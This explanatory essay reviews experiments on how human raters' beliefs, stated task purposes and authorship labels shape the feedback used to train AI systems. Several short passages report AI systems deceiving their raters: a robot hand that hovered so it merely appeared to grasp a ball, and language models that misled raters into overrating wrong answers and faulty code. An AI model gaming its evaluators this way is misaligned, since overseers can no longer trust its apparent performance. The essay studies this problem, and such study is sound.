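*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Participants again changed their behaviour to teach an AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit themselves. The researchers then invited them to play again and told them that no AI would learn from their responses this time. Those who had trained an AI earlier kept their changed behaviour.

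The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. Another possible explanation is that people like to be consistent, and the first session settled their view of what counts as an acceptable offer. In Slovic's terms, they may have constructed a preference while training the AI and then reused it. The result covers only people who came back for a second session.

Either way, the finding could matter to companies that use the same people for different jobs. OpenAI's contractors, for instance, had to reverse their priorities between producing training data and doing the final evaluations. If the earlier task still influences people, telling them that the purpose has changed may not be enough to change how they judge.

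The researchers didn't ask participants why they played as they did. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a Washington University in St. Louis news article about the study, Kool says participants "could just be taking the easy way out." He suggests that the experiment may simply have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. On this explanation, participants weren't thinking about the AI's future.

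Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, ran three experiments in which an AI would learn from participants how to respond to offers of money. Some participants would make offers to the AI they had trained in a follow-up session. If one of them accepted $2 in the first session, they would collect the money and also teach the AI to accept $2 from them later. Participants rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have earned money in both sessions.

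The researchers take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. Earlier work does link rejection to emotion. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* reviews studies in which people who had been made sad rejected more unfair offers, while Buddhist meditators and people told to reappraise their emotions accepted more.

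Still, someone could reject a $2 offer after careful thought because they believe an AI should reject stingy offers, and that choice would look the same as one made in anger. The experiments make it hard to argue that people were training the AI for their own profit, but they don't show whether they were pursuing a goal or just reacting to a bad offer.

### Dictators who train an algorithm

The dictator game removes the responder's power to reject, so one player decides how to divide the money and the other has to accept it. Dictators have no unfair offer to be angry about and no rejection to fear, so their generosity is better evidence of concern for the other player.

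In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) ran an online version with students from Goethe University Frankfurt. All participants first earned 1,200 points by searching for sequences in grids of zeros and ones, so both members of a pair had worked equally hard for the money. The dictator then made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points. In most of them, the "selfish" option gave the dictator more and the receiver less.

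Next, a random forest, an algorithm that combines the predictions of many decision trees, learned from these 30 choices and predicted what the dictator would do in a 31st round. Both players received the points from this predicted choice and from one randomly picked round of the first 30, so the algorithm's decision counted for as much as all of the dictator's own decisions put together. On average, participants earned about €13.

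Every participant knew about the algorithm, so the experiment doesn't test whether people behave differently when they know that they are training an AI. It tests whether they care what the AI will do with their data. A companion paper, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, used the same game and the same baseline group to study what happens when several people train the algorithm together. The table gives results from both papers for the rounds where the two players' interests conflicted:

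| What the algorithm did | Dictators | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from one dictator and decided for that dictator's pair (baseline) | 34 | 66.0% |
| Also helped decide for a future pair | 34 | 68.3% |
| As above, and the dictator received half of the future dictator's payoff | 30 | 73.0% |
| As above, with a 50% chance of receiving half of the future receiver's payoff instead | 31 | 48.4% |
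| Baseline, with a 50% chance that the two players' payoffs in round 31 would be swapped | 32 | 58.2% |
| Learned from one dictator but decided only for a different pair | 30 | 68.5% |
| Learned from two dictators and decided for both of their pairs | 34 | 80.1% |
| Learned from the dictator and 99 others | 29 | 80.3% |

Telling dictators that their choices would affect a future pair made no significant difference. Neither did giving them a financial interest in how the future dictator fared. But when dictators might receive the future receiver's share, their selfish choices fell from 73% to 48%, and they took about 41% longer over each decision. The researchers compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will hold in it.

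Self-interest explains some of this, since a dictator who might be paid as a receiver has a reason to teach the algorithm to treat receivers well. To find out how much, the researchers calculated how often a purely selfish person would choose the selfish option over all 30 rounds. That person would choose it 80% of the time when the swap affected only the payment from the future pair, and 70% of the time when it affected the dictator's own round 31. The real dictators chose it 59% and 64% of the time, respectively, so they were less selfish in the condition where they had more financial reason to be selfish.

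That suggests some real concern for the future pair, but the evidence is weak. The difference between 59% and 64% wasn't statistically significant. The same comparison was significant for the conflict rounds in the table, but it stayed significant under only some of the researchers' corrections for running many tests. The fall from 73% to 48% stayed significant under all of them.

In the companion paper, dictators' selfish choices rose from 66% to 80% when they shared the training with others. The increase was almost the same whether the dictator supplied half of the data or only 1%. People seem to have reacted to no longer being solely responsible rather than to the exact size of their influence.

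Responsibility seems to explain these results better than money does. A dictator with little influence over round 31 earns less from training the algorithm and might take more in the earlier rounds to make up for it. The researchers tested this explanation with the group whose algorithm decided only for a different pair. These dictators couldn't affect their own payment in round 31 at all, yet they were about as selfish as the baseline group. The published version, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025), *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality*, reaches the same conclusion and describes large shared datasets as "an excuse for selfish behavior".

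The groups were small, and both papers use the same 34 baseline dictators, so an unusually generous baseline would have distorted the results of both. The baseline probably wasn't unusually generous, since two other groups in similar positions also chose selfishly about 68% of the time.

The researchers also asked dictators to predict what an algorithm trained on other people's choices would do in three situations. Dictators who expected more selfishness were more selfish themselves, by about 9 percentage points for each selfish prediction. The link was weaker and not statistically significant for those who shared the training with 99 others. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that people who barely affect the result don't need other people's selfishness to justify their own. But selfish people may just assume that others resemble them. Some groups also had only 29 or 30 dictators, so the differences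 in the strength of the link could be due to chance.

### Why the two sets of games differ

Treiman's participants insisted on fairness even when only strangers would face the AI, while the Frankfurt dictators seemed indifferent to strangers unless they might end up in the weaker position themselves. The results conflict less than they seem to because the researchers made different comparisons. Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew about the training with people who didn't. All of the Frankfurt dictators knew about it, so if knowing made them more generous, it did so in every group, including the baseline.

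Where the two teams made similar comparisons, their results agree. In Treiman's second experiment, people behaved the same whether they or strangers would interact with the AI. In the Frankfurt experiment, dictators behaved much the same whether the algorithm would decide for their own pair or for another pair. This suggests that people care less than one might expect about who will interact with the AI.

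Each game also involves a different kind of fairness. Responders who reject $2 out of $10 are objecting to unfair treatment of themselves, and their anger at the proposer favors the same choice as any wish to teach the AI fairness. A dictator can teach fairness only by giving money to someone else. A reminder about AI training could therefore plausibly make people less willing to accept unfair offers without making them more generous.

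Reminders may matter too. Treiman's participants saw one before every offer, while the Frankfurt instructions explained the algorithm before the first choice. People can know that a machine is learning from them and still not think about it at the time. In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), most participants understood that their thermostats learned from their adjustments, but several hadn't considered this while changing the temperature. One thermostat had a "Save" button and the other had a "Save & Learn" button. The researchers thought the "Save & Learn" label might have helped people keep the learning in mind. This is plausible, but the researchers relied on interviews and didn't measure the label's effect.

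The amount of money involved is another possible reason. Treiman's responders risked a few cents, while the dictators divided several euros. Treiman and colleagues cite research showing that people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, and they acknowledge that their effect might disappear with larger sums.

Finally, the Frankfurt groups may have been too small to detect a moderate effect. In the conflict rounds, dictators who knew about a future pair chose selfishly 2.3 percentage points more often than the baseline group. Given the reported standard errors, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 10 points less often to 14 points more often. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't rule out a fair amount of concern for strangers.

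The results probably differ mostly because the comparisons and the kinds of fairness were different, so they could all be correct. A dictator game in which only some people knew that their answers would train an AI would show whether that knowledge makes people generous or only less willing to accept a bad deal.

### Purpose, effort and leniency

A stated purpose may also affect how hard people work. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2013) hired about 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label cells in medical images. They told one group that the task was to mark tumour cells to help medical researchers. They gave the other two groups no explanation, but told one of them that its labels would be discarded.

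People who thought they were helping medicine were more likely to take the job than people given no explanation, and they labelled more images, but the quality of their work didn't differ significantly. People who expected the researchers to discard their labels did as much work as the group given no explanation, but the quality was lower.

Carelessness is harder to spot in chatbot comparisons than in cell images because there is often no correct answer to check against. It also affects the data differently from a change of standards. Suppose 73% of raters prefer answer A. If a fifth of all raters stop reading and pick at random, A's share falls to about 68%, which is still a majority. If learning the purpose of the task instead makes raters care about a different quality, most could choose B.

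Research on job appraisals shows that a rating's purpose can also affect leniency. *Where All the Children Are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1997) is a meta-analysis of 22 studies. It found that ratings given for administrative purposes, such as pay and promotion decisions, were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings given for research or to help employees develop. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move an average employee to about the 63rd percentile of the research ratings.

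Managers have reasons to be lenient that chatbot raters lack. They may have to explain a low rating to the employee, keep working with that person and see them lose a raise. If knowing that their answers will train an AI affects raters at all, it could just as easily make them stricter, as it did Treiman's responders. Being stricter by the same amount on every answer would leave most pairwise comparisons unchanged.

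### From games to chatbot answers

Professional raters nearly always know that they are training or testing an AI, so a company can't use its own raters as a control group like Treiman's. If this knowledge changes their judgments, it affects the whole dataset, and the change would show up only when raters are compared with ordinary users, not with each other. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about their business plan may enjoy a flattering answer, but choose the frank one when working as a rater because they are thinking about what the AI should learn.

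Treiman and colleagues treat this kind of shift as a problem for algorithms that aim to learn people's preferences without bias. It is a problem for a company that wants to predict which answers users will like. But many companies want to know how their model should behave, and a rater who is thinking about that has arguably answered the right question. A responder who would normally accept $2 but rejects it when training an AI isn't necessarily confused, since what they would accept and what they want machines to offer can differ.

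People can also choose to teach an AI worse behavior than their own. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Rating companies can check the people they hire, which Microsoft couldn't do with Twitter users, but a rater with a political cause could influence a model less noticeably than Tay's users did.

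The money in the games makes it hard to predict the size of any effect on chatbot raters. Raters should find it easier to act on their principles because they lose nothing by choosing the more principled answer. But if most of the rejections in the ultimatum game came from anger at being offered an insulting share of $10, much of the effect could disappear when people compare two explanations of a tax form.

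Real raters share responsibility for training an AI with many other people. OpenAI's 40 or so contractors each supplied about 2.5% of the data on average, and the thousands of people behind Meta's Community Alignment dataset each supplied far less. In the Frankfurt experiment, sharing the training with just one other person made dictators more selfish. Raters can't take money from a receiver, but those who feel unimportant can save effort by reading less carefully. Chandler and Kapelner's results fit that concern, although some of their workers were told that their work would be thrown away, which is more discouraging than learning that you are one of thousands.

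No published experiment appears to have given two groups of raters the same pairs of chatbot answers and told only one group that its choices would train a model. Researchers usually give everyone the same explanation. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a paper on biases in models that predict human preferences, raters in four studies of length, structure, jargon and sycophancy all read that they were helping researchers "studying better evaluation practices for text generated from AI models". The same message warned them that the researchers couldn't accept submissions that were careless or lacked enough detail. Because all the raters read the same instructions, the four studies are easier to compare, but their results can't show whether the stated purpose or the warning affected anyone's ratings.

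Such an effect should be easiest to find when the answer people enjoy reading differs from the one they would want an AI to learn, as with the flattering and frank verdicts on a business plan. Knowing about the training seems unlikely to change many choices between Zuma and Ramaphosa, except by making raters check the answer more carefully.

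## What raters believe the AI can do

A rater who knows that an AI will learn from their choice still has to guess how well the AI will perform after learning. For example, a video clip might show a self-driving car reaching a fork, where one road is short but runs along a cliff and the other is long and safe. The cliff road is better only if the car drives skillfully. The clip ends soon after the fork, so a rater judging which turn was better must guess how well the car would drive the rest of the way.

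Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that raters fill this gap with their beliefs about what the AI can do. The paper examines whether those beliefs change raters' choices and which beliefs raters ought to have.

### The driver the rater expects

The two main formulas from the driving game leave no room for such beliefs. Partial return ignores everything after the clip, and regret assumes that a perfect driver takes over when the clip ends. Dandekar and colleagues, who include one of the researchers behind the driving game, replace the perfect driver with the driver that the rater expects. In the simplest case, where a rater compares two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same situation $s$, the chance of preferring $a$ is

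$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{Q^{\hat{\pi}}(s,a)}}{e^{Q^{\hat{\pi}}(s,a)} + e^{Q^{\hat{\pi}}(s,b)}}$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the rater's belief about how the AI will behave, and $Q^{\hat{\pi}}(s,a)$ is the total reward the rater expects if the AI takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows $\hat{\pi}$. The reward reflects what the rater wants, such as arriving quickly and not going over a cliff. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, but the scores now depend on the rater's beliefs as well as on what the rater wants.

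A small game makes the effect easy to calculate. The AI can play safe, which is worth 0, or take a risk, which is worth +1 if it wins and −1 if it loses. A rater who expects a 10% chance of losing values the risk at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and should usually prefer it. If the true chance of losing is 70%, the risk is really worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4, and the AI should play safe. The formula gives the following choices for raters with different beliefs:

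| Chance of losing that the rater expects | Value of the risk | Raters who choose the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 73% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 69% |
| 50% | 0.0 | 50% |
| 70% | −0.4 | 40% |

All of these raters want the AI to win and care equally about losing, so they disagree only because they have different beliefs about how good the AI is.

The company sees only the choices, and another rater could make the same choices for a different reason. A rater who expects the AI to lose 70% of the time but barely minds losing would also value the risk at about 0.8 if a loss were worth +0.71 to that rater (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.71 ≈ 0.8). If a training algorithm uses the AI's true loss rate and is designed on the assumption that raters know that rate, it will infer that the optimistic rater doesn't mind losing. That mistake could carry over to other tasks in which losing matters more.

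### Which belief a rater should have

Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should judge according to what the AI will really be capable of. Raters might naturally assume that the AI will be perfect, since that is what the company is trying to build, but in the risk game, a rater who assumes this teaches the AI to take a gamble that it will usually lose. The researchers also prove an upper bound on how much performance the trained AI can lose when raters' beliefs differ from the ideal ones, and this bound gets tighter as the beliefs get closer to the ideal.

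A single decision shows why a bound like this can exist. Suppose a rater's value for each option is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the rater overvalues one option by $\varepsilon$ and undervalues the other by $\varepsilon$, so the option that looks better can be worse by at most $2\varepsilon$. The optimistic rater in the game overvalues the risky option by 1.2 and values the safe option correctly. The risky option is worse by 0.4, well within the limit of 2.4. In a longer task, the AI can make many misjudged choices, and the losses can add up.

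Small errors in raters' beliefs may not affect their feedback. A rater who expects a 55% chance of losing is wrong by 15 percentage points but still gives the risk a negative value, so they tend to give the right answer. Beliefs matter most when the true odds are far from what raters assume and the values of the two options are on opposite sides of zero.

The proof assumes that raters choose as the formula describes. Its guarantee about beliefs also doesn't cover other problems, such as careless raters or too few comparisons. And the ideal belief is hard to supply in practice, because what the AI will be able to do depends partly on how it is trained on the raters' choices. For example, a company that can measure how its current model drives still has to predict how the next one will drive.

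Dandekar and colleagues also tested the idea in a grid world, a simple game in which an agent moves from square to square. They simulated the raters, which let them set the raters' beliefs. They varied how much noise affected the agent, and compared raters who assumed a perfect agent with raters who had accurate beliefs. Raters who assumed a perfect agent often produced a worse one, as the theory predicts.

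Accurate beliefs didn't always give the better result, however. At a noise level of 0.1, the agent scored 3.11 when the simulated raters assumed perfection, more than twice the 1.47 it scored when their beliefs were accurate. This doesn't contradict the proof, which limits how bad the result can be but doesn't show that accurate beliefs always give the best one. The agent was close to perfect at this noise level, so the two beliefs should have led to similar choices. The gap suggests that other features of training can matter more than a modest error in beliefs.

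### Two videos of a driver

Simulated raters follow the formula because the researchers program them to, so Dandekar and colleagues ran a driving study to test whether people's beliefs affect their choices too. One group watched a video of safe driving, another watched unsafe driving, and a third watched neither. Everyone then made 15 comparisons. If people use their beliefs about the driver, those who saw safe driving should be more willing to approve of a risky route, because they expect the car to handle it.

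The two video groups gave significantly different answers (p = 0.015). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, where 0 would mean the groups overlapped completely and 1 would mean everyone in one group scored higher than everyone in the other. Ignoring ties, a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random person from the other group about 65% of the time. That is a noticeable effect, but plenty of people who saw the unsafe driver must have tolerated more risk than people who saw the safe one.

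Neither video group differed significantly from the group that saw no video, but this is only weak evidence against the result because each group had just 46 people. If each video accounted for half of the difference between the two video groups, a comparison with the no-video group would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time. The bigger problem is that the results don't show which video caused the difference. The safe video may have raised people's confidence, or the unsafe one may have lowered it, and a company that wants to correct its raters' beliefs would need to know what they believe to begin with.

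The researchers recruited 259 people to get those three groups of 46, so they left out nearly half. They also used only the answers that people were most confident about. There is a reasonable case for both decisions, since someone who misunderstands a task can't show how beliefs affect a considered judgment, and guesses can hide a real effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded an even larger share of their participants in their main experiment on question wording, and Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences from the data for Anthropic's assistant, so the practice isn't unusual.

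But leaving people out after they have watched a video is riskier than screening them beforehand, because the video can affect who remains. Suppose the unsafe driving made cautious people sure of their answers and bold people unsure. Keeping only confident answers would then make the group that watched it look more cautious, even if nobody had changed their mind about any route. The result is also fairly imprecise, since with 46 people per group the true value of Cliff's delta could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1 to over 0.5. The study is decent evidence that beliefs about an AI's ability can affect the choices of attentive people who feel sure of their answers. It is weaker evidence about the average rater, whose hesitant answers often end up in the training data too.

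The videos may not have worked by changing beliefs. A video of dangerous driving could remind people how unpleasant a crash is, making them more cautious even if they thought no worse of the AI. It could also suggest that the study was about safety. A version of the study could help separate these explanations by telling some people that the driver in the video was not the one they were about to judge. If the video still had the same effect, beliefs about the skill of the driver being judged couldn't be the reason.

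### Honest and dishonest ways to change beliefs

If a short video can change raters' choices, a company could use one to improve its data or to steer raters toward the answers it wants. Dandekar and colleagues therefore distinguish truthful calibration from manipulation. Truthful calibration means giving raters accurate information about the AI so that they judge with a realistic idea of what it can do, while manipulation means giving them a false impression so that they produce preferences someone else has chosen.

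The study itself had to mislead some participants, at least mildly, because a safe video and an unsafe one can't both accurately represent the same driver. That is normal in an experiment testing whether beliefs matter, but a company that did the same to its raters would be misleading them about the system they were helping to build.

A company has two reasons not to tell raters that its agent is perfect, even though the grid-world exception shows that raters who assume this sometimes produce a better agent. First, accurate beliefs did better in other settings, so the company would rarely know in advance when the false belief would help. Second, raters' answers are supposed to carry information about what people want. If the company chooses raters' beliefs to get the answers it would like, the labels will reflect what the company wants instead.

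Being truthful with raters also takes more than showing them real examples. A company could show them ten real clips in which its AI drives well and leave out ten in which it drives badly. The raters would then believe the AI drives better than it does.

Even a fair sample can mislead people, because they have to guess from a few examples what the AI will do in other situations. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa and colleagues call this the human generalization function, which describes how confident someone is that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises their finding that people were good at using a person's performance on one task to predict that person's performance on another, but bad at doing the same for a language model. The same paper describes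 work by Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people expect a model to struggle with what humans find hard.

A rater who watches a model solve a difficult physics problem may assume that it can also handle a task that looks much easier. That assumption would usually be right about a human physicist, but it is less reliable for a model. Vafa and colleagues show that such mistakes can even make a better model do worse in use. In an example of theirs, one model is better than another at every question, but people misjudge what it can do and give it more of the questions it gets wrong. Demonstrations therefore work best when they resemble the task raters are about to judge. A company that wants raters to know how often its AI fails on long programming tasks should probably show them examples of those tasks or simply tell them the failure rate.

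### Checking an AI's suggestions

Raters also form beliefs about an AI by working with it, which many now do as part of the job. In pre-annotation, a common arrangement, an AI suggests a label and a person accepts or corrects it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested in *Bias in the Loop* whether people's first few encounters with the AI affect how they treat its later suggestions.

Earlier research gave reason to expect that raters' beliefs about an AI's abilities would affect their feedback. It had found that people often lose faith in an algorithm after watching it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans overall. Another study found that people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors.

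Beck and colleagues showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants had to say whether the number was correct. ("Scope 3" covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) There was no AI; the researchers had written the suggestions themselves, which let them control where the errors appeared. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then saw the same seven suggestions in random order, four of which were wrong.

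The first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to how people handled the other seven. People who had started with three errors were about as accurate as the others, missed about as many errors and wrongly flagged about as many correct numbers. The study was large enough that in another comparison, a gap of only two percentage points in accuracy, 68% against 66%, was statistically significant, so an effect of early errors could have gone unnoticed only if it was very small. The researchers had also registered their hypotheses in advance, and leaving out people who gave the same answer to all ten tables didn't change the result.

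People's general opinions about AI predicted how well they performed, even though the task had right answers and did not depend on taste, as rating AI-labelled writing can. A week before the task, some of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation, in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those who liked AI less caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also flagged more numbers that were correct.

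Four of the seven suggestions in Beck and colleagues' task were wrong, which favoured raters who distrusted the AI, so the results don't show that companies should hire people who dislike AI. Someone who rejected every suggestion without looking would have scored 57%, and someone who accepted them all would have scored 43%. Suppose a sceptic catches 5 percentage points more of the errors than an enthusiast but wrongly flags 5 points more of the correct suggestions. With this mix of suggestions, the sceptic would score 0.7 points higher. If only one suggestion in 20 were wrong, the sceptic would score 4.5 points lower.

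The researchers couldn't assign people's attitudes at random either, so something else may explain the link. For instance, sceptics may be generally more careful. The link remained when the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, but those controls don't rule out a difference in carefulness. More than half of the participants hadn't taken the survey, and they performed much like the people who liked AI. Beck and colleagues suggest that this group is closest to the workers a company would ordinarily get.

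### Why the videos worked and the early errors didn't

Both experiments tried to change what people thought of an AI before they judged its work. The driving study apparently succeeded, with 46 people in each group, while the other failed with about 1,400. The simplest explanation is that the driving result was partly luck, and that beliefs about ability matter less than Dandekar and colleagues think. Someone would need to repeat the driving study with more people and fewer exclusions to rule that out. But differences between the two tasks could also explain the results.

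The most important difference is probably that people could check the emissions figures. The correct number was usually in the table in front of them, so they could find it without relying on their opinion of the AI. Raters in the driving study couldn't look up what the car would do next. Raters' beliefs about the AI should therefore influence their judgments most when they have little evidence to check.

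Raters' beliefs about how often the AI makes errors can change their feedback when they can't check its work reliably. Suppose two raters each check a number, and both checks suggest that it is wrong. Before checking, one thought the AI made errors 20% of the time, and the other thought 60%. If their checks are right 95% of the time, they should now be 83% and 97% sure that the number is wrong, so both will flag it. If their checks are right only 60% of the time, they should be 27% and 69% sure, so only the second rater will flag it.

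In Beck and colleagues' tables, people caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count. If beliefs matter where checking is hard, the early errors should have had the most effect on how often people caught this last kind. The main comparison combined all seven tables, so it could have hidden a small effect on the hardest ones.

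The early errors may also not have changed anyone's beliefs. The task didn't correct people who accepted a wrong number, so they couldn't learn from errors they missed. Everyone also knew the AI was fallible, because the tutorial had shown them one correct and one incorrect suggestion. The groups' experiences also became more alike. After three tables, one group had seen the AI fail every time and the other had never seen it fail, but by the end the first group had seen seven errors in ten tables and the second had seen four. The researchers didn't measure how reliable people thought the AI was after the first three tables, so it isn't clear whether people's beliefs stayed the same or changed without affecting their work.

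Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have come to the task with beliefs about AI that were too firm for a few examples to change, or may have judged each suggestion on its own. The link with attitudes fits the first explanation a little better, because people's general opinion of AI shouldn't have mattered if they had considered only the table. But the link may exist only because sceptics are more careful, in which case it isn't evidence of how firmly people hold their beliefs.

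The effort required to reject a suggestion had a clearer effect than early experience did. The researchers required half of the participants to type the correct number whenever they rejected a suggestion, and those people rejected fewer suggestions. They presumably had the same opinion of the AI as everyone else, so a company that looked only at acceptance rates could easily mistake its raters' reluctance to type for trust in the AI.

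People who compare chatbot answers can check some things, such as whether an answer names the right president. Their beliefs about the AI should make little difference there unless those beliefs stop them from checking. But they have to predict whether an AI that has just proposed an ambitious redesign of a company's software can finish it. A rater who expects it to get stuck halfway should prefer a modest repair, while one who expects it to succeed might prefer the redesign. When the task is a single self-contained answer, raters have no later behaviour to predict, so the kind of beliefs that Dandekar and colleagues describe should matter much less. No study seems to have tested this by giving groups of raters different information about what a language model can do and having them judge the same unfinished work.

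### Beliefs about what the AI has already done

Raters can be wrong about what an AI has done as well as about what it will do. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using ratings from people who watched videos of it. The hand sometimes got good ratings for hovering between the camera and the ball, which only made it look as if it was holding the ball. In more recent work by Wen and colleagues, language models misled people with limited time or knowledge into thinking that wrong answers and faulty programs were better than they were.

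Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that researchers work out what the rater believed and account for it when using the rating. If a rater praises the robot hand because they think it grasped the ball, when it only hovered, the praise is good evidence that they like grasping, not hovering.

Their model describes behaviour as a set of features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". A rater who sees an observation $o$ gives it the score

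$$G_O(o) = \sum_{\omega} \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R(\omega)$$

Here $\omega$ is a feature, $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the rater believes the feature is present, and $R(\omega)$ is how much the rater values it. The behaviour's true value has the same form, but replaces the rater's beliefs with the features actually present. Suppose grasping is worth 10 and hovering is worth nothing. A rater who mistakes hovering for grasping gives a score of 10. An algorithm that accounts for the rater's belief can assign the 10 points to grasping and zero to hovering.

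This works only if raters' beliefs vary enough. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a rater fails to notice a security flaw in a program. If raters believe that every program they see is secure, their scores contain no information about how much a security flaw would bother them, however many programs they rate. Researchers can solve this by including some programs in which raters recognise a flaw. If a rater gives 5 points to a working program that seems secure and 1 point to a working program with an obvious flaw, the flaw lowers the score by 4 points. An algorithm with information about a hidden flaw in another program can then subtract those 4 points, even though the rater never noticed the flaw. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that researchers can recover the true values uniquely if the beliefs that raters form across all observations cover, in a precise mathematical sense, the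 combinations of features that can occur.

Nobody has a list of the features that people use to judge software, or a record of what each rater believed about each program. Lang and Forré show that a richer set of features can stand in for an exact copy of the rater's beliefs, as long as researchers can translate it into the rater's own features. They propose taking these richer features from the internal workings of a large AI model, since researchers have had some success in finding human concepts there. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper is purely theoretical. It assumes that people's values add up feature by feature, and the main version also assumes that raters can give an exact score and not just choose between two options.

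The same approach could, in principle, correct for beliefs about ability. In the risk game, an algorithm given the rater's expected 10% chance of losing could infer from enough choices that a win was worth +1 and a loss −1. It could then use the true chance, 70%, to calculate that the AI should play safe, without anyone having to change the rater's mind. Dandekar and colleagues tried to set raters' beliefs with a video, and Beck and colleagues with three early suggestions. Correcting for beliefs instead would avoid any question of manipulation, but a company would need to know what each rater believed for every comparison.

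## Telling raters that an AI or a human wrote the text

Raters may judge an answer differently if they think a machine wrote it. To test this, researchers give all raters the same text and randomly assign each one to be told that an AI or a human wrote it. If raters who are told an AI wrote it give lower scores, the label caused the difference, unless it arose by chance. Comparing ratings of AI text with ratings of human text can't isolate the label's effect, because the texts also differ.

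Some experiments compare an AI label with no label, which is a weaker test because people guess the author when they aren't told. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), one group saw an AI-written message with no author named. Of that group, 39% thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. An AI label would therefore have only confirmed what almost a third of them already believed.

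### Swapping the labels on two passages

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one story, about an argument on a bus, in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. They asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a style such as science fiction or Cockney. Each person judged five pairs.

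One group saw the passages marked only A and B. Another saw accurate labels, "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". For the last group, the researchers swapped the labels. They also gave the same task to 13 AI judges, language models that do the work of a human rater. The table shows how often each chose GPT-4's passage:

| Labels | People | AI judges |
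|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The Bradley-Terry formula can separate the effect of the label from the appeal of the text. Among people, GPT-4's passages trailed by 0.09 points with correct labels and led by 0.47 with swapped ones. If the human label adds a fixed bonus to whichever passage carries it, that bonus is half the 0.56-point difference between these results, or 0.28. Without labels, GPT-4's passages would lead by the midpoint, 0.19 points. People should then choose them 54.7% of the time, close to the 55.3% in the unlabelled group.

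A bonus of 0.28 is modest. If two passages were equally good, people would pick the one labeled as human-written about 57% of the time. The AI judges, with a bonus of 0.72, would pick it about 67% of the time.

Every labelled pair had one human label and one AI label, so the swap can't show whether people marked GPT-4 down or marked Queneau up. People may also have favoured Queneau's name because he is a famous author. Haverals and Martin checked this with two other pairs of labels, "written by an award-winning AI" with "written by a human", and "AI-authored" with "Human-authored". The bias was about as large as before, but only AI judges took part, so respect for Queneau could still explain some of the 13.7-point swing among people.

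### Penalties and null results

Raj, Berg and Seamans avoided the problem of fame in most of the 16 experiments they ran for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026). Their 27,491 participants read a poem or story, usually one written by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that an AI was the author, and usually told the others that it was "a participant in a prior study", a credit that carries little prestige.

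In an early report, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), the same researchers found no meaningful penalty for the AI label on short stories but did find one on emotional first-person poems. They suspected that people object to AI authorship only when the writing seems distinctly human. Later experiments varied the narrator, the emotion and whether the characters were people, animals, aliens or robots, but none of these changed the penalty consistently. According to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a news article from Michigan Ross, Berg's business school, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, so a story that would have scored 5 out of 7 would get about 4.7.

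In one experiment, participants also gave human-written stories lower ratings when they thought an AI had written them, so poor writing by ChatGPT doesn't explain the penalty. The stories had won a competition between 2018 and 2022 (*Online Appendix*).

Studies of news show a similar pattern. In a 2026 meta-analysis of 31 studies, Kim, Lee and Park found that AI labels caused a small, statistically significant drop in the credibility of both the article and its source. The drop was larger when a human had actually written the article. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) had a representative sample of British adults read an article about universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with a note that ChatGPT had generated it.

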